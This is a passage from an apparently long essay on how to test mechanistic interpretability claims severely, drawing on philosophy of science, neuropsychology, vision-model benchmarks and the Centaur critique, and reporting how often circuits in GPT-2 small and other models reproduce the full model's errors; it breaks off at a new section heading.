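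$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.69$$

The 10% in this calculation is the quantity Mayo asks about. Weinstein finds van Fraassen's reply reasonable but thinks the problem persists. One difficulty is that someone who designed a theory to give 43 learns nothing when it does.

Like the physicist, interpretability researchers often know about an anomaly before they know whether their explanation reproduces it. They may know for months that GPT-2 small outputs "John" on a certain prompt without knowing what a proposed circuit outputs when they ablate everything else. Running the circuit can then provide new evidence about the old anomaly, as long as they did not choose the circuit's components to produce that output.

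### Overfitting

In a 2004 paper, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a statistical reason to prefer successful predictions over explanations of data already known. Any set of data contains some accidental features. A theorist who has seen all the data may overfit by adding complications to match them, and the resulting theory will do badly on new data. A theorist who saw only half the data and correctly predicted the rest probably did not overfit the first half. A successful prediction is thus a sign that the theorist built the theory well, but readers don't need this sign if they can check directly how the theorist balanced fit against simplicity.

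One way to strike that balance is the Akaike information criterion, which Hitchcock and Sober discuss. In one form it scores a model as

$$\log L - k$$

where *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model and *k* is the number of quantities the researcher adjusted to fit them. Einstein adjusted none to fit Mercury. Vulcan needed at least a mass and a distance to explain a single number.

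A mechanistic claim can overfit known anomalies. Suppose a researcher believes that a model compares decimals by value, then learns that it ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The researcher could add an exception for decimals of unequal length, then another for 9.9 and 9.05 if the model gets that pair right. Each exception makes the claim fit the pair that prompted it, so that pair can no longer test the claim. Only other pairs can. Similarly, researchers who extend a circuit to fit a model's errors need to check it on new errors.

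### Freezing the claim

Interpretability researchers can write new prompts in minutes, whereas astronomers in 1915 could not produce new cases like Mercury's orbit. Researchers can therefore use a known anomaly to suggest a mechanism and new cases to test it. This works only if they fix the claim before they see the new cases. For a circuit, that means specifying the components and connections, the ablation method and its substitute values, and the rule for reading off an answer. A claim that leaves the ablation method open amounts to several claims, one of which may pass by luck.

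The cases can also be sealed, meaning that someone other than the claim's author chooses them and keeps them private until the author has frozen the claim. The inputs need to be secret, not just the outputs, because anyone with access to the model can run it on a known input and see the output.

Researchers can make both commitments visible through preregistration, depositing a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before the study. Rubin (2025) explains what this can reveal in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*. Suppose a researcher plans three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports only the one that succeeds. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, so the minimum severity is 0.86, not the 0.95 that readers would infer from the published test. Readers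 with the plan can see the two missing tests. Rubin argues that none of this affects Popper's measure of severity, which takes no account of unreported tests.

### Deviating from the plan

Researchers often change a plan for good reasons. Rubin's example is a study whose authors planned to compare two groups with Student's t-test, which assumes that both groups vary by the same amount. When the data turn out otherwise, they switch to Welch's t-test, which does not need that assumption. This makes the analysis more valid, but Rubin argues that it also lowers severity in Mayo's sense. Her account judges a procedure by how it would perform over many repetitions, and in other repetitions other surprises would have led to other changes. Nobody knows how many tests, *k*, the full procedure contains, so nobody can calculate its error rate,

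$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

where α is the error rate of a single test. This applies even if the researchers happened to make no changes this time, provided they would have made some if the data had called for it. A plan that forbids all changes avoids the problem, but gives invalid results whenever its assumptions fail.

If Rubin is right, most preregistration does little to make tests more severe in Mayo's sense. In the surveys he cites, between 59% and 93% of preregistered psychology studies departed from their plans, as did about three quarters of preregistered studies across five fields.

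Others are more lenient. Mayo and the statistician David Cox think a correction is needed when researchers switch analyses because the new one gives a more impressive result, but not when they switch because it suits the data better. Rubin replies that when the new analysis does both, readers would have to know why the researchers switched. The psychologist Daniël Lakens thinks reviewers can judge a deviation by checking what other defensible analyses would have shown.

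Rubin is right that the error rate is unknown, but it may still be close to the planned one. His formula assumes the tests are independent, whereas alternative analyses of the same data usually agree. For instance, when the two groups are the same size, Student's and Welch's tests calculate the same statistic and differ only in the cut-off. Researchers can also write foreseeable changes into the plan. They might agree to drop any case on which the model no longer gives the recorded output, and to check this before running the circuit. But dropping a case after the circuit has failed it could let a false claim survive any number of failures.

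### Numerical bars fixed in advance

A threshold set before the analysis can still be useless. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds in advance for a complete description of a small transformer (the same type of network as GPT-2) trained to track nested brackets.

| What McCann compared | Threshold | Result on the main network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the description and the network (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
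| Weights of the description and the network (mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | Zero by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing one component's activity (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| Predicted and measured losses from ablating one component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

The weights matched because McCann had built the description from the network's own weights. The two correlations were high because the predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effects, apart from small rounding errors. The original plan was to predict the effects with a quick estimate called attribution patching. Its correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. After McCann replaced it, the correlations rose above 0.9995.

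This deviation reduced severity far more than a switch between t-tests, because the new test, unlike the original, could not fail. McCann acknowledges this and warns readers not to treat these passes as evidence about the mechanism. The same comparisons could and did fail when McCann used one network to predict effects in a separately trained network, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

### Blind prediction on fresh networks

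*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure, Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating test data, and test it blind on new networks. They then alter the mechanism directly, with controls, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Finally, they check whether the claim still holds under unfamiliar conditions without retuning settings.

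Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state at each step. The proposed mechanism involved "input-invariant" dimensions of that state. The results were as follows:

- **Predict.** On 300 fresh networks, the registered criterion scored 0.97 on a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. At the cut-off chosen in advance, 97.8% of the networks it flagged were true positives, and it found 92.0% of all the positives.
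- **Intervene.** Altering the weights behind the proposed mechanism broke it in 393 out of 393 trials.
- **Validate.** The claim held in 160 out of 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale.

Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed against thresholds registered in advance. Publishing this count is useful because it shows that the thresholds could reject a claim and lets readers see how many hypotheses were tested to find the survivors. A survivor could still have passed by luck. If all 15 were false and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 54% of the time. The later stages make luck a much less likely explanation for the mechanism that went through all three.

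The procedure is designed for claims about populations of networks, where researchers can train new networks as new cases. A claim about GPT-2 small concerns a single network, so the new cases have to be new prompts. Bugaud's test also measured accuracy over many networks and did not require the mechanism to predict any particular odd output.

### When the case set is public

If a field agrees on a set of designated cases and publishes it, the cases gradually stop being a test. Researchers will check new claims against the set while developing them, and revise the ones that fail. Even if each researcher is honest and makes only a few attempts, together they may make thousands.

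Suppose the set has ten cases with two possible answers each, and a false account has an even chance of matching the model on each case. A single false account then has about a one in a thousand chance of passing all ten. The table shows how quickly the chance that at least one false account passes rises as more are tried, assuming the accounts succeed or fail independently.

| False accounts tried | Chance that at least one passes all ten cases |
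|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% |

An automated circuit search can easily try 10,000 combinations of components. A false account that passes the published cases will look as good as a true one on those cases, but its chance of passing ten new cases is again about one in a thousand.

Developers can also spoil a case by training a model to answer it correctly. Newer models often say correctly that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they compare decimals differently or have just learned the answer to a famous question. Cases for a fixed model such as GPT-2 small do not have this problem.

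Keeping part of the set sealed helps, but each use reveals something about it. If the custodian reports a score for every submission, a researcher can change one part of an explanation at a time and keep whatever raises the score, without seeing a case. Reporting only a pass or a fail and limiting the number of submissions slows this. The custodian could also publish a rule for generating cases, such as "a one-digit decimal against a smaller two-digit one", and draw new examples for each test. A researcher could still tailor a claim to the rule, but to pass reliably the claim would have to be right about the whole class of inputs, which is much harder than fitting ten known answers.

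## Single cases in psychology and the dispute over models of human vision

Psychologists also have to infer mechanisms from behaviour, and two of their research traditions do so from particular failures. Neuropsychologists study people with brain damage, and some arithmetic researchers study the exact wrong answers children give. Both depart from the more common practice of averaging over people or problems. Vision scientists are now having a similar dispute over whether deep neural networks see as people do.

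### Two patients with opposite memory problems

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. Afterwards Molaison could still repeat a string of digits of normal length, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. In 1969 and 1970 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described the opposite pattern in K.F., a patient in London with damage to the left side of his brain. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits he had just heard, yet he learned and remembered lists of words normally.

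A patient who has lost one ability but kept another shows a dissociation. H.M.'s case alone does not establish that immediate and lasting memory depend on different mechanisms, because both might depend on a single system that damage affects first in its more demanding task, forming lasting memories. If so, nobody should lose immediate memory and keep lasting memory, but K.F. did. Two patients with opposite patterns form a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists treat as evidence for at least two mechanisms that damage can affect separately.

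K.F. was also a difficult case for Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1968 theory that information passes through a short-term store on its way into long-term memory. If the theory is right, someone whose short-term store holds only one or two items should learn lists badly, but K.F. did not. Defenders could reply that he had lost only a store for spoken material. This auxiliary assumption implied that he would do better with digits he saw than with digits he heard, and he did.

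#### Averages and atypical patients

Alfonso Caramazza argued in 1986 that neuropsychologists should base theories of normal cognition on studies of single patients. Researchers can only infer from a patient's performance which mental process an injury has disrupted, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different processes. Averaging their scores makes sense only if they have lost the same one. But researchers can establish that only by analysing each patient separately, and by then the average adds little.

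Suppose one patient scores 90% on immediate recall and 10% on lasting recall, and another scores 10% and 90%. Their average is 50% on both, which suggests a general weakness of memory that neither patient has.

Critics replied that one patient may be atypical. The patient's brain may have been unusual before the injury, or the patient may have found new ways of doing the task since. Clinics also see many patients and tend to publish the striking ones. Caramazza assumed that healthy people's cognitive systems share the same basic organisation, so one patient can be informative about everyone. Researchers can rule out chance by testing the same patient many times, but they need other patients to check this assumption.

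In 1995 David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that read words aloud through their meanings. Damage in one place impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage in another place did the reverse, although no part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word. Lesions of the same size in the same place also varied in their effects. This pattern of opposite impairments, called a double dissociation, therefore shows that two abilities depend on a system in different ways, but not that each has its own component.

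Plaut's result applies directly to ablation in language models. The worry that a patient may be atypical matters less for these models, because a claim about GPT-2 small need not hold for any other network.

### Children's exact wrong answers

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton proposed that many of children's subtraction mistakes come from following a definite but faulty procedure. They called the faulty steps bugs, as in a computer program. They broke subtraction into small steps, wrote incorrect versions of those steps, and had a computer run the resulting procedures on the problems in a child's test. A diagnosis had to reproduce the child's answers, including the right ones.

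The correct answer to 305 − 128 is 177. To subtract 8 from 5, the child has to borrow from the next column, which contains a zero. A child with the "borrow from zero" bug changes the zero to 9 but forgets to take 1 from the 3. The columns then give 15 − 8 = 7, 9 − 2 = 7 and 3 − 1 = 2. The child therefore writes 277, which is 100 too high, while other bugs give other answers.

| Procedure | 253 − 118 | 305 − 128 |
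|---|---|---|
| Correct | 135 | 177 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 145 | 223 |
| Borrow from zero: change 0 to 9 and stop | 135 | 277 |
| Borrow across zero: skip the 0 and take from the next digit | 135 | 87 |

The two borrowing bugs give the right answer to 253 − 118, so this sum cannot reveal them. Each of the four procedures gives a different answer to the second sum.

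A total score is much less informative. If three of the 20 subtraction problems on a test require borrowing from a zero, a child with the "borrow from zero" bug scores 85%, the same as a child who understands subtraction but makes three careless slips. An answer of 277 is evidence of the bug, but it isn't conclusive, because a careful child might once forget to reduce the 3. Brown and Burton therefore looked for a procedure that fitted the child's answers across the whole test.

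The method can overfit. A catalogue of 100 bugs allows 4,950 pairs, and one pair may match a child's answers by luck. Predicting the child's answers to new sums would be a better test, but Kurt VanLehn, who continued this work, found that many children's bugs changed between tests only days apart. A wrong prediction may therefore mean that the diagnosis was false or that the child has since changed procedure. Researchers studying a fixed language model can rule out the second explanation.

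### Benchmarks for models of vision

During the 2010s, deep networks became very good at naming the objects in photographs. In 2017, the last year of the main competition, 29 of 38 teams scored above 95%. Some neuroscientists concluded that these networks are the best available models of how people and monkeys recognise objects. They use the network to explain the brain, whereas interpretability researchers want to explain the network itself. The evidence is similar in both fields, consisting mainly of scores averaged over many inputs.

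The best-known benchmark, Brain-Score, combines tests of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour. For brain activity, researchers show the same images to the network and to a monkey, then fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to the response of each recorded neuron. Another common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares the two systems indirectly:

1. For every pair of images, researchers measure how differently the network responds to the two.
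2. They do the same for the brain.
3. They calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences.

A high RSA score means that images which produce similar activity in the brain also tend to produce similar activity in the network.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue against relying on such scores in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They borrow the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one, although the two work differently. Neural networks, too, often reach an answer in a different way from people. When researchers added to each photograph a single pixel whose position indicated the category, networks learned to use the pixel and ignored the objects.

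Marin Dujmović and colleagues tested whether a network that relies on this kind of shortcut could still get a high RSA score. They trained one on photographs in which the position of a small patch revealed the category, with the patches placed close together for categories that produced similar activity in a monkey's visual cortex. The network's RSA score was about as high as that of networks trained on ordinary photographs, even though it classified the images by their patches. Getting a high RSA score was therefore a very weak test of the claim that the network recognises objects as a monkey does.

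Bowers and colleagues also point to practical weaknesses in Brain-Score. Its tests for the area most closely associated with object recognition used data from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network ranked in the top ten on one data set for an early visual area, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with 0.245. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predicted brain activity fairly well, much as partly random sparse autoencoders did well on interpretability tests.

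### Changing one thing at a time

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models with controlled experiments, which change one property of an image and measure the effect. The networks reproduced few of the many results psychologists have from such experiments. For example, when an image has the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, people usually see a cat. Networks trained on photographs tend to rely on the texture. One labelled such an image "elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

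Training can make networks rely more on shape, but they may still use it differently from people. In an experiment with silhouettes, networks did worse when the outline was jagged than when the parts were in the wrong places. The opposite was true of people, which suggests that they use the overall shape while the networks use local details.

In the experiment on relations between parts, John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to identify simple figures made of connected lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. In one kind, a single line moved so that it joined its neighbour from below instead of above, or the reverse. This changed one relation but kept the parts and most of the image the same. In the other kind, two lines moved further, which changed more of the image but kept every part above or below the same neighbours.

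| Altered figure | Change in the image | Relations between parts | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational variant | Smaller | One changed | Rarely mistook it for the original | Mistook it for the original |
| Pixel variant | Larger | All preserved | Often mistook it for the original | Mistook it for the original |

In a later study, networks treated both kinds as the original even after researchers had explicitly trained them on relations of this kind, so a lack of relevant training does not fully explain the result. The experiment is informative because an account based on relations and one based on overall similarity predict different responses to the same figures.

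Crowding is another example. People find it harder to judge whether one short line is to the left or right of another when a square surrounds the lines. Adding more squares makes the judgement easier again, apparently because people group the squares together and see the lines separately. Standard networks do not show this improvement. A model that Stephen Grossberg and colleagues designed to group shapes reproduces some of it.

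These phenomena are less specific than a designated case because each is a difference between conditions, measured over many trials. A model could show the right difference while giving the wrong answer for most individual images.

### The commentators' replies

In *Going after the bigger picture*, one of the commentaries published with the paper, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) agree that predictive power is not enough, but call it "a necessary condition and a good starting point". They say that even early studies of deep networks, such as one that varied an object's shape and category independently, tested specific hypotheses. In their view, researchers can learn from the failures how to improve the networks. They add that the older psychological models Bowers and colleagues admire each cover a narrow range of phenomena, whereas deep networks have to process an actual image from the start.

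Bowers and colleagues quote several other objections in their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023). Bradley Love and Robert Mok called the laboratory findings "cognitive science trivia" and saw little point in falsifying models that everyone knows to be incomplete. Tal Golan and colleagues warned that controlled experiments reflect their designers' assumptions and can miss how hard it is to see in realistic conditions, so models should be tested in both controlled and realistic conditions. James DiCarlo and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, complained that the critics had not offered a better model.

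Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon deep networks. Improving them is the first of four approaches their original paper recommends. They consider the ability to process photographs useful but not required, because a model that handles only line drawings may still explain how people use the relations between parts. They also reject the contrast between prediction and experiment, because controlled experiments test predictions too and can also show which property of the image a successful prediction depends on.

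They concede that networks have had some successes. One network that learned without labels reproduced human illusions about how glossy a surface is, while networks trained with labels did not. They were also surprised by a finding that networks are sensitive to certain shape features that people rely on, and then replicated it.

Op de Beeck and Bracci are right that one network's failure does not refute deep networks in general. But the same reasoning limits what a high score can establish, since networks with very different designs often score similarly. Whether prediction is necessary depends on the claim. A theory of how people recognise objects in photographs has to predict something about photographs, whereas a theory of how people group shapes does not.

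Adding controlled experiments to a benchmark does not help if the scoring averages over them. Brain-Score already included a study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues with 17 image manipulations, but it combined the results into an overall score, which hid the effect of each manipulation. DiCarlo and colleagues announced that they would add another controlled experiment. Bowers and colleagues welcomed this, but asked that models be judged by whether they reproduce the effect of the manipulation.

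### Severe tests and negative results

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, explicitly tied their criticism to Mayo's theory of severity. They also blamed peer review, which they said rewards researchers for finding similarities between networks and people.

Mayo took up their argument in a January 2026 blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. She agrees that many of the celebrated similarities fail even her minimal requirement, because nobody had done anything that would have revealed a different mechanism. She objects to calling the findings of experiments like the one on relations between parts "negative results", because in statistics a null result often means only that researchers failed to find an effect. She prefers "falsifying results" because people and networks responded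 differently in these experiments, which counts directly against the claim that they use the same mechanism.

She adds that altering a network until its answers match people's would not restore the claim that the two use the same features. Researchers would have to test the altered network on new phenomena, as they would any explanation adjusted to fit a known anomaly.

When Mayo asked whether the field was changing, Jeffrey Bowers replied in a comment on the post that there had been some progress, such as a Brain-Score competition to design tests that models fail. But conferences had rejected MindSet, his group's set of controlled tests for vision models, three times. One reviewer complained that the tests did not make clear how to improve the models. A test can show that an explanation is false without supplying a better one, though an engineer would understandably want to know how to improve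 the model.

### Centaur

Bowers's other example was Centaur, a language model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They trained it on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest.

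Their main score was the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(\text{the person's choice on trial } t)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to that choice and *T* is the number of trials. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.56 for cognitive models designed for particular tasks. This is like giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of 64% instead of 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, which Bowers gives as 159 out of 160.

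Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. For example, after training on a task about spaceships travelling to planets, it predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets better than a specialised model did. These tests were harder than predicting new participants in familiar experiments, but the score was still an average over choices.

#### Predicting choices and producing them

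When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its prompt contains that person's earlier choices. A very poor model of the mind can predict well with this information. Suppose someone chooses one slot machine for 50 rounds, then switches to another for the next 50. A model that always repeats the previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but it never switches if it has to play by itself.

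Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a task like this. One of two options paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than the original Llama did. When each model played by itself, however, Llama adapted to the swap more like the simulated learner, and some runs of Centaur did not adapt at all. Centaur therefore had the better average score but did worse on the behaviour the task was designed to measure. The simulated learner was a simple mathematical model, so the result is limited evidence about human behaviour.

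Namazova and colleagues' second task did use human data. People choosing between two options tend to explore more before settling on the one that looks better if they have six choices left rather than one. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model, but it did not show this effect when it made its own choices.

Binz and colleagues had run the same task and reached a more favourable conclusion. They let Centaur make its own choices, which they called a much stronger test than prediction, and it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. They also reported that Centaur and people had a similar tendency to explore uncertain options. The two groups measured different things, and a model can earn as many points as people without changing its choices over time as they do, but the results on exploration are harder to reconcile.

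#### Recalling 256 digits

Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur with a more direct manipulation. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Bowers reports in his comment that Centaur could often recall 256 correctly. In a reaction-time task, it also gave accurate answers with a reaction time of 1 millisecond, or any other time the researchers asked for. Its training data had included both digit-span and reaction-time experiments.

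The digit result makes sense because the digits stay in the prompt, where Centaur's attention heads can copy them, whereas a person has to hold them in memory. A model with a human-like memory and a model that copies from its prompt would both answer correctly on a list of five digits, but they should give very different answers on a list of 256. The long list is therefore close to a designated case, and the copying account passes it. This test relies only on the well-established fact that people's immediate memory is limited, not on a detailed theory of human memory.

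*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a 2025 paper by Bowers and colleagues, concludes that the Centaur model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition. According to Bowers, *Nature* declined to publish the criticism. The editor said that Centaur's developers had acknowledged it was not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to match people in "extreme situations". *eLife* also rejected the paper, objecting that the criticism depended on one result that different training might change.

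The defence that Centaur is not a theory has some merit. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the model did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, and that he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new theories. If nobody claims that Centaur works as the mind does, there is no such claim for its digit span to refute. But the defence also means that Centaur's success in 159 experiments is not evidence about the mechanisms of the mind.

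It also does not protect everything the developers said. Binz and colleagues wrote that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. A memory test with 256 digits can be described in words, but Centaur behaves nothing like a person in it. The developers could limit their claim to experiments similar to those in the training data, but they would then need to say how similar the experiments must be.

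The reply from *eLife* raises a different issue. Further training might well give Centaur a digit span of seven, and the new model would then pass this test. The old model's failure would still be just as relevant to claims about the old model. Passing the test would not show whether the new model had a limited memory or had merely learned to make mistakes after the seventh digit. Researchers could investigate this by varying something else that affects human memory, such as how long the words take to say or whether they sound alike.

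Other critics focus on the gap between behaviour and mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur reproduces this mixture, but the paper argues that the model has no explicit mechanism for the kind of planning the task is meant to detect.

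Centaur may still be useful for research that does not depend on how it works. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it in place of human participants while an AI system designed experiments and developed theories of how people choose. The study then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and reports that theories developed this way can generalise to humans.

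## Whether circuits reproduce the model's own errors

Centaur can recall 256 digits, which counts against it as an account of human memory because people can't. A circuit can fail as an account of a model in the same way, by correctly answering a prompt that the full model gets wrong. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model answers them correctly, then compared each circuit with the model on each group.

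### Two kinds of agreement

For each prompt *x*, they fixed a set of candidate answers. The model's choice, $\hat{y}_M(x)$, is the candidate with the highest logit. The circuit's choice, $\hat{y}_C(x)$, is the candidate with the highest logit when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If $y(x)$ is the correct answer, correct agreement and error agreement are

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y)$$

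Error agreement requires a circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney". A circuit that prefers "Sara" answers correctly but does not match the model it is supposed to explain.

The study used three groups of tasks:

- **Indirect object identification.** GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The researchers ran the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others.
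- **Docstring completion.** A small four-layer transformer without MLPs has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function, out of 14 candidates. It was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts.
- **Benchmark tasks.** Three larger models answered multiple-choice science questions from a test called ARC, which has an easy and a challenge set. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also did subtraction.

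The first error count covers only the choice between two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of such prompts right, probably because answers like "the" also count as errors there. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show how well circuits reproduce those other mistakes.

Earlier researchers had found some of the circuits by hand, and three automated methods found the rest. ACDC deletes connections one at a time and keeps each deletion that barely changes the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning trains gates that can shut off individual connections. For indirect object identification and docstrings, the objective of all the automated searches was to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes, rather than to produce the right answer.

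### Indirect object identification

The table gives the results under mean ablation. The last column combines the two kinds of agreement, weighted by the test set's 99,116 correct answers and 884 errors.

| Account | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
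| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning (256–268 connections) | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| "The model always names the indirect object" | – | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

With two candidate names, random guessing would match half of the model's errors. Three of the four circuits matched far fewer, so their answers on these prompts lean towards the correct name rather than just being noisy.

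The claim in the last row describes no mechanism and only restates that the model is good at the task, yet it agrees with the model on more prompts than any of the four circuits does. A circuit can beat this claim on overall agreement only by reproducing more of the model's errors than it adds of its own. The hand-found circuit reproduces about 134 of the 884 errors, but names the wrong person on roughly 500 prompts that the model gets right. A pass mark of 95% overall agreement therefore has no severity against a rival mechanism that always finds the indirect object. The 884 errors provide a severe test because such a rival reproduces none of them. They are also fixed before anyone runs a circuit, as designated cases must be.

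The figures vary substantially with the choice of ablation. For the hand-found circuit, error agreement was 10.0% under optimal ablation, 15.2% under mean ablation and 40.6% under resample ablation. Resample ablation also gave this circuit its lowest faithfulness score and reduced its correct agreement to 91.2%. At that rate, the circuit would name the wrong person about 9,000 times on 100,000 prompts, and only about 360 of those answers would match an error by the model. Error agreement is therefore hard to interpret without correct agreement, because it can rise when a circuit makes more mistakes of every kind.

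### Where the gap shrinks

On the docstring task with mean ablation, the circuit found by hand agreed with the model on 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. Resample ablation reduced this gap from 41 percentage points to 8, but mostly by lowering agreement on correct answers to 47.2%.

The EAP-IG docstring circuit is an exception. Under mean ablation it reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, and under resample ablation it reproduced 66.3% of both. A random guess among 14 candidates would match about 7%, so this circuit captures much of what leads the model to particular wrong answers. Its faithfulness score under mean ablation was 0.651, whereas the hand-found circuit scored 1.017 but reproduced about half as many errors. Under optimal ablation, however, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 89.9% of correct answers but only 60.0% of errors.

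One possible explanation of the gap is that automated searches use data with too few model errors, and the benchmark tasks help test this. Google's Gemma-2 2B gets 38.4% of the ARC-Challenge training questions wrong, so the search had plenty of errors to use. The resulting circuit, with 1% of the model's connections, still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

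### Whether the errors are only near-ties

A model often errs when its top two candidates have almost the same logit. Ablation changes every logit slightly, which can be enough to reverse the order of the two. A circuit might therefore reproduce few of the model's errors even if it contains whatever causes them.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce fewer of the model's errors than its correct answers because the errors are fragile, with small margins that ablation easily reverses. They matched errors with correct answers whose margins were within 0.1 logits, and found partners for 805 of the 884 errors on indirect object identification. If fragility explained the gap, the circuit should also have reversed many of the matched correct answers. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit kept 94.9% of those answers and reproduced 14.8% of the matched errors. A gap remained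 for all four circuits under all three ablations.

The matched figures also help explain why the ablation matters so much. Since there are only two names, a circuit carries information about the model's errors only if it picks the wrong name more often on prompts the model gets wrong than on equally close prompts the model gets right.

| Circuit and ablation | Names the wrong person when the model is right | Names the wrong person when the model errs | Difference |
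|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, optimal | 1.6% | 10.2% | 8.6 points |
| Hand-found, mean | 5.1% | 14.8% | 9.7 points |
| Hand-found, resample | 28.7% | 40.0% | 11.3 points |
| EAP-IG, mean | 18.1% | 42.4% | 24.3 points |
| EAP-IG, resample | 26.6% | 51.8% | 25.2 points |

In this comparison, the hand-found circuit distinguishes errors from other close decisions by about 10 points, whichever ablation the researchers use. Most of the jump from 15% to 40% comes from a general increase in wrong answers.

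The objection has more support on the science questions. On ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct choices, but only 46.7% of the correct choices that were close. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so the gap reversed for close decisions. For Gemma on ARC-Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching in circuits with 5–20% of the connections. Subtraction yielded only 20 matched errors, too few to support a conclusion.

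### Attempts at repair

The researchers then ran a separate experiment with ACDC on indirect object identification. To give errors more influence on the search, they changed the weight or number of errors in the prompts used to find the circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 9.3% | 98.7% |
| Errors given half the total weight | 37.0% | 91.0% |
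| 500 errors and 500 correct answers | 44.2% | 91.4% |

Both changes have large drawbacks. At the error rate of the main test set, with reweighting, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors per 100,000 prompts, but it would also disagree with the model on about 7,600 more prompts that the model gets right.

Another attempt took the substitute activations from prompts that the model gets wrong. This raised agreement on the model's errors, but adding a constant to the wrong name's logit raised it at least as much, with about the same loss of agreement on correct answers. The constant contains no information about particular prompts, so the improvement is weak evidence that the new activations restored anything that causes the errors.

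Shifting the logits worked better for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B on ARC-Challenge. On 169 questions, adding a fixed correction to each answer letter's logit raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. That circuit's output seems to have been biased towards certain letters. But the correction came from outside the circuit, so a researcher who wanted to keep it would have to say what in the model has the same effect.

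### Restoring the missing heads

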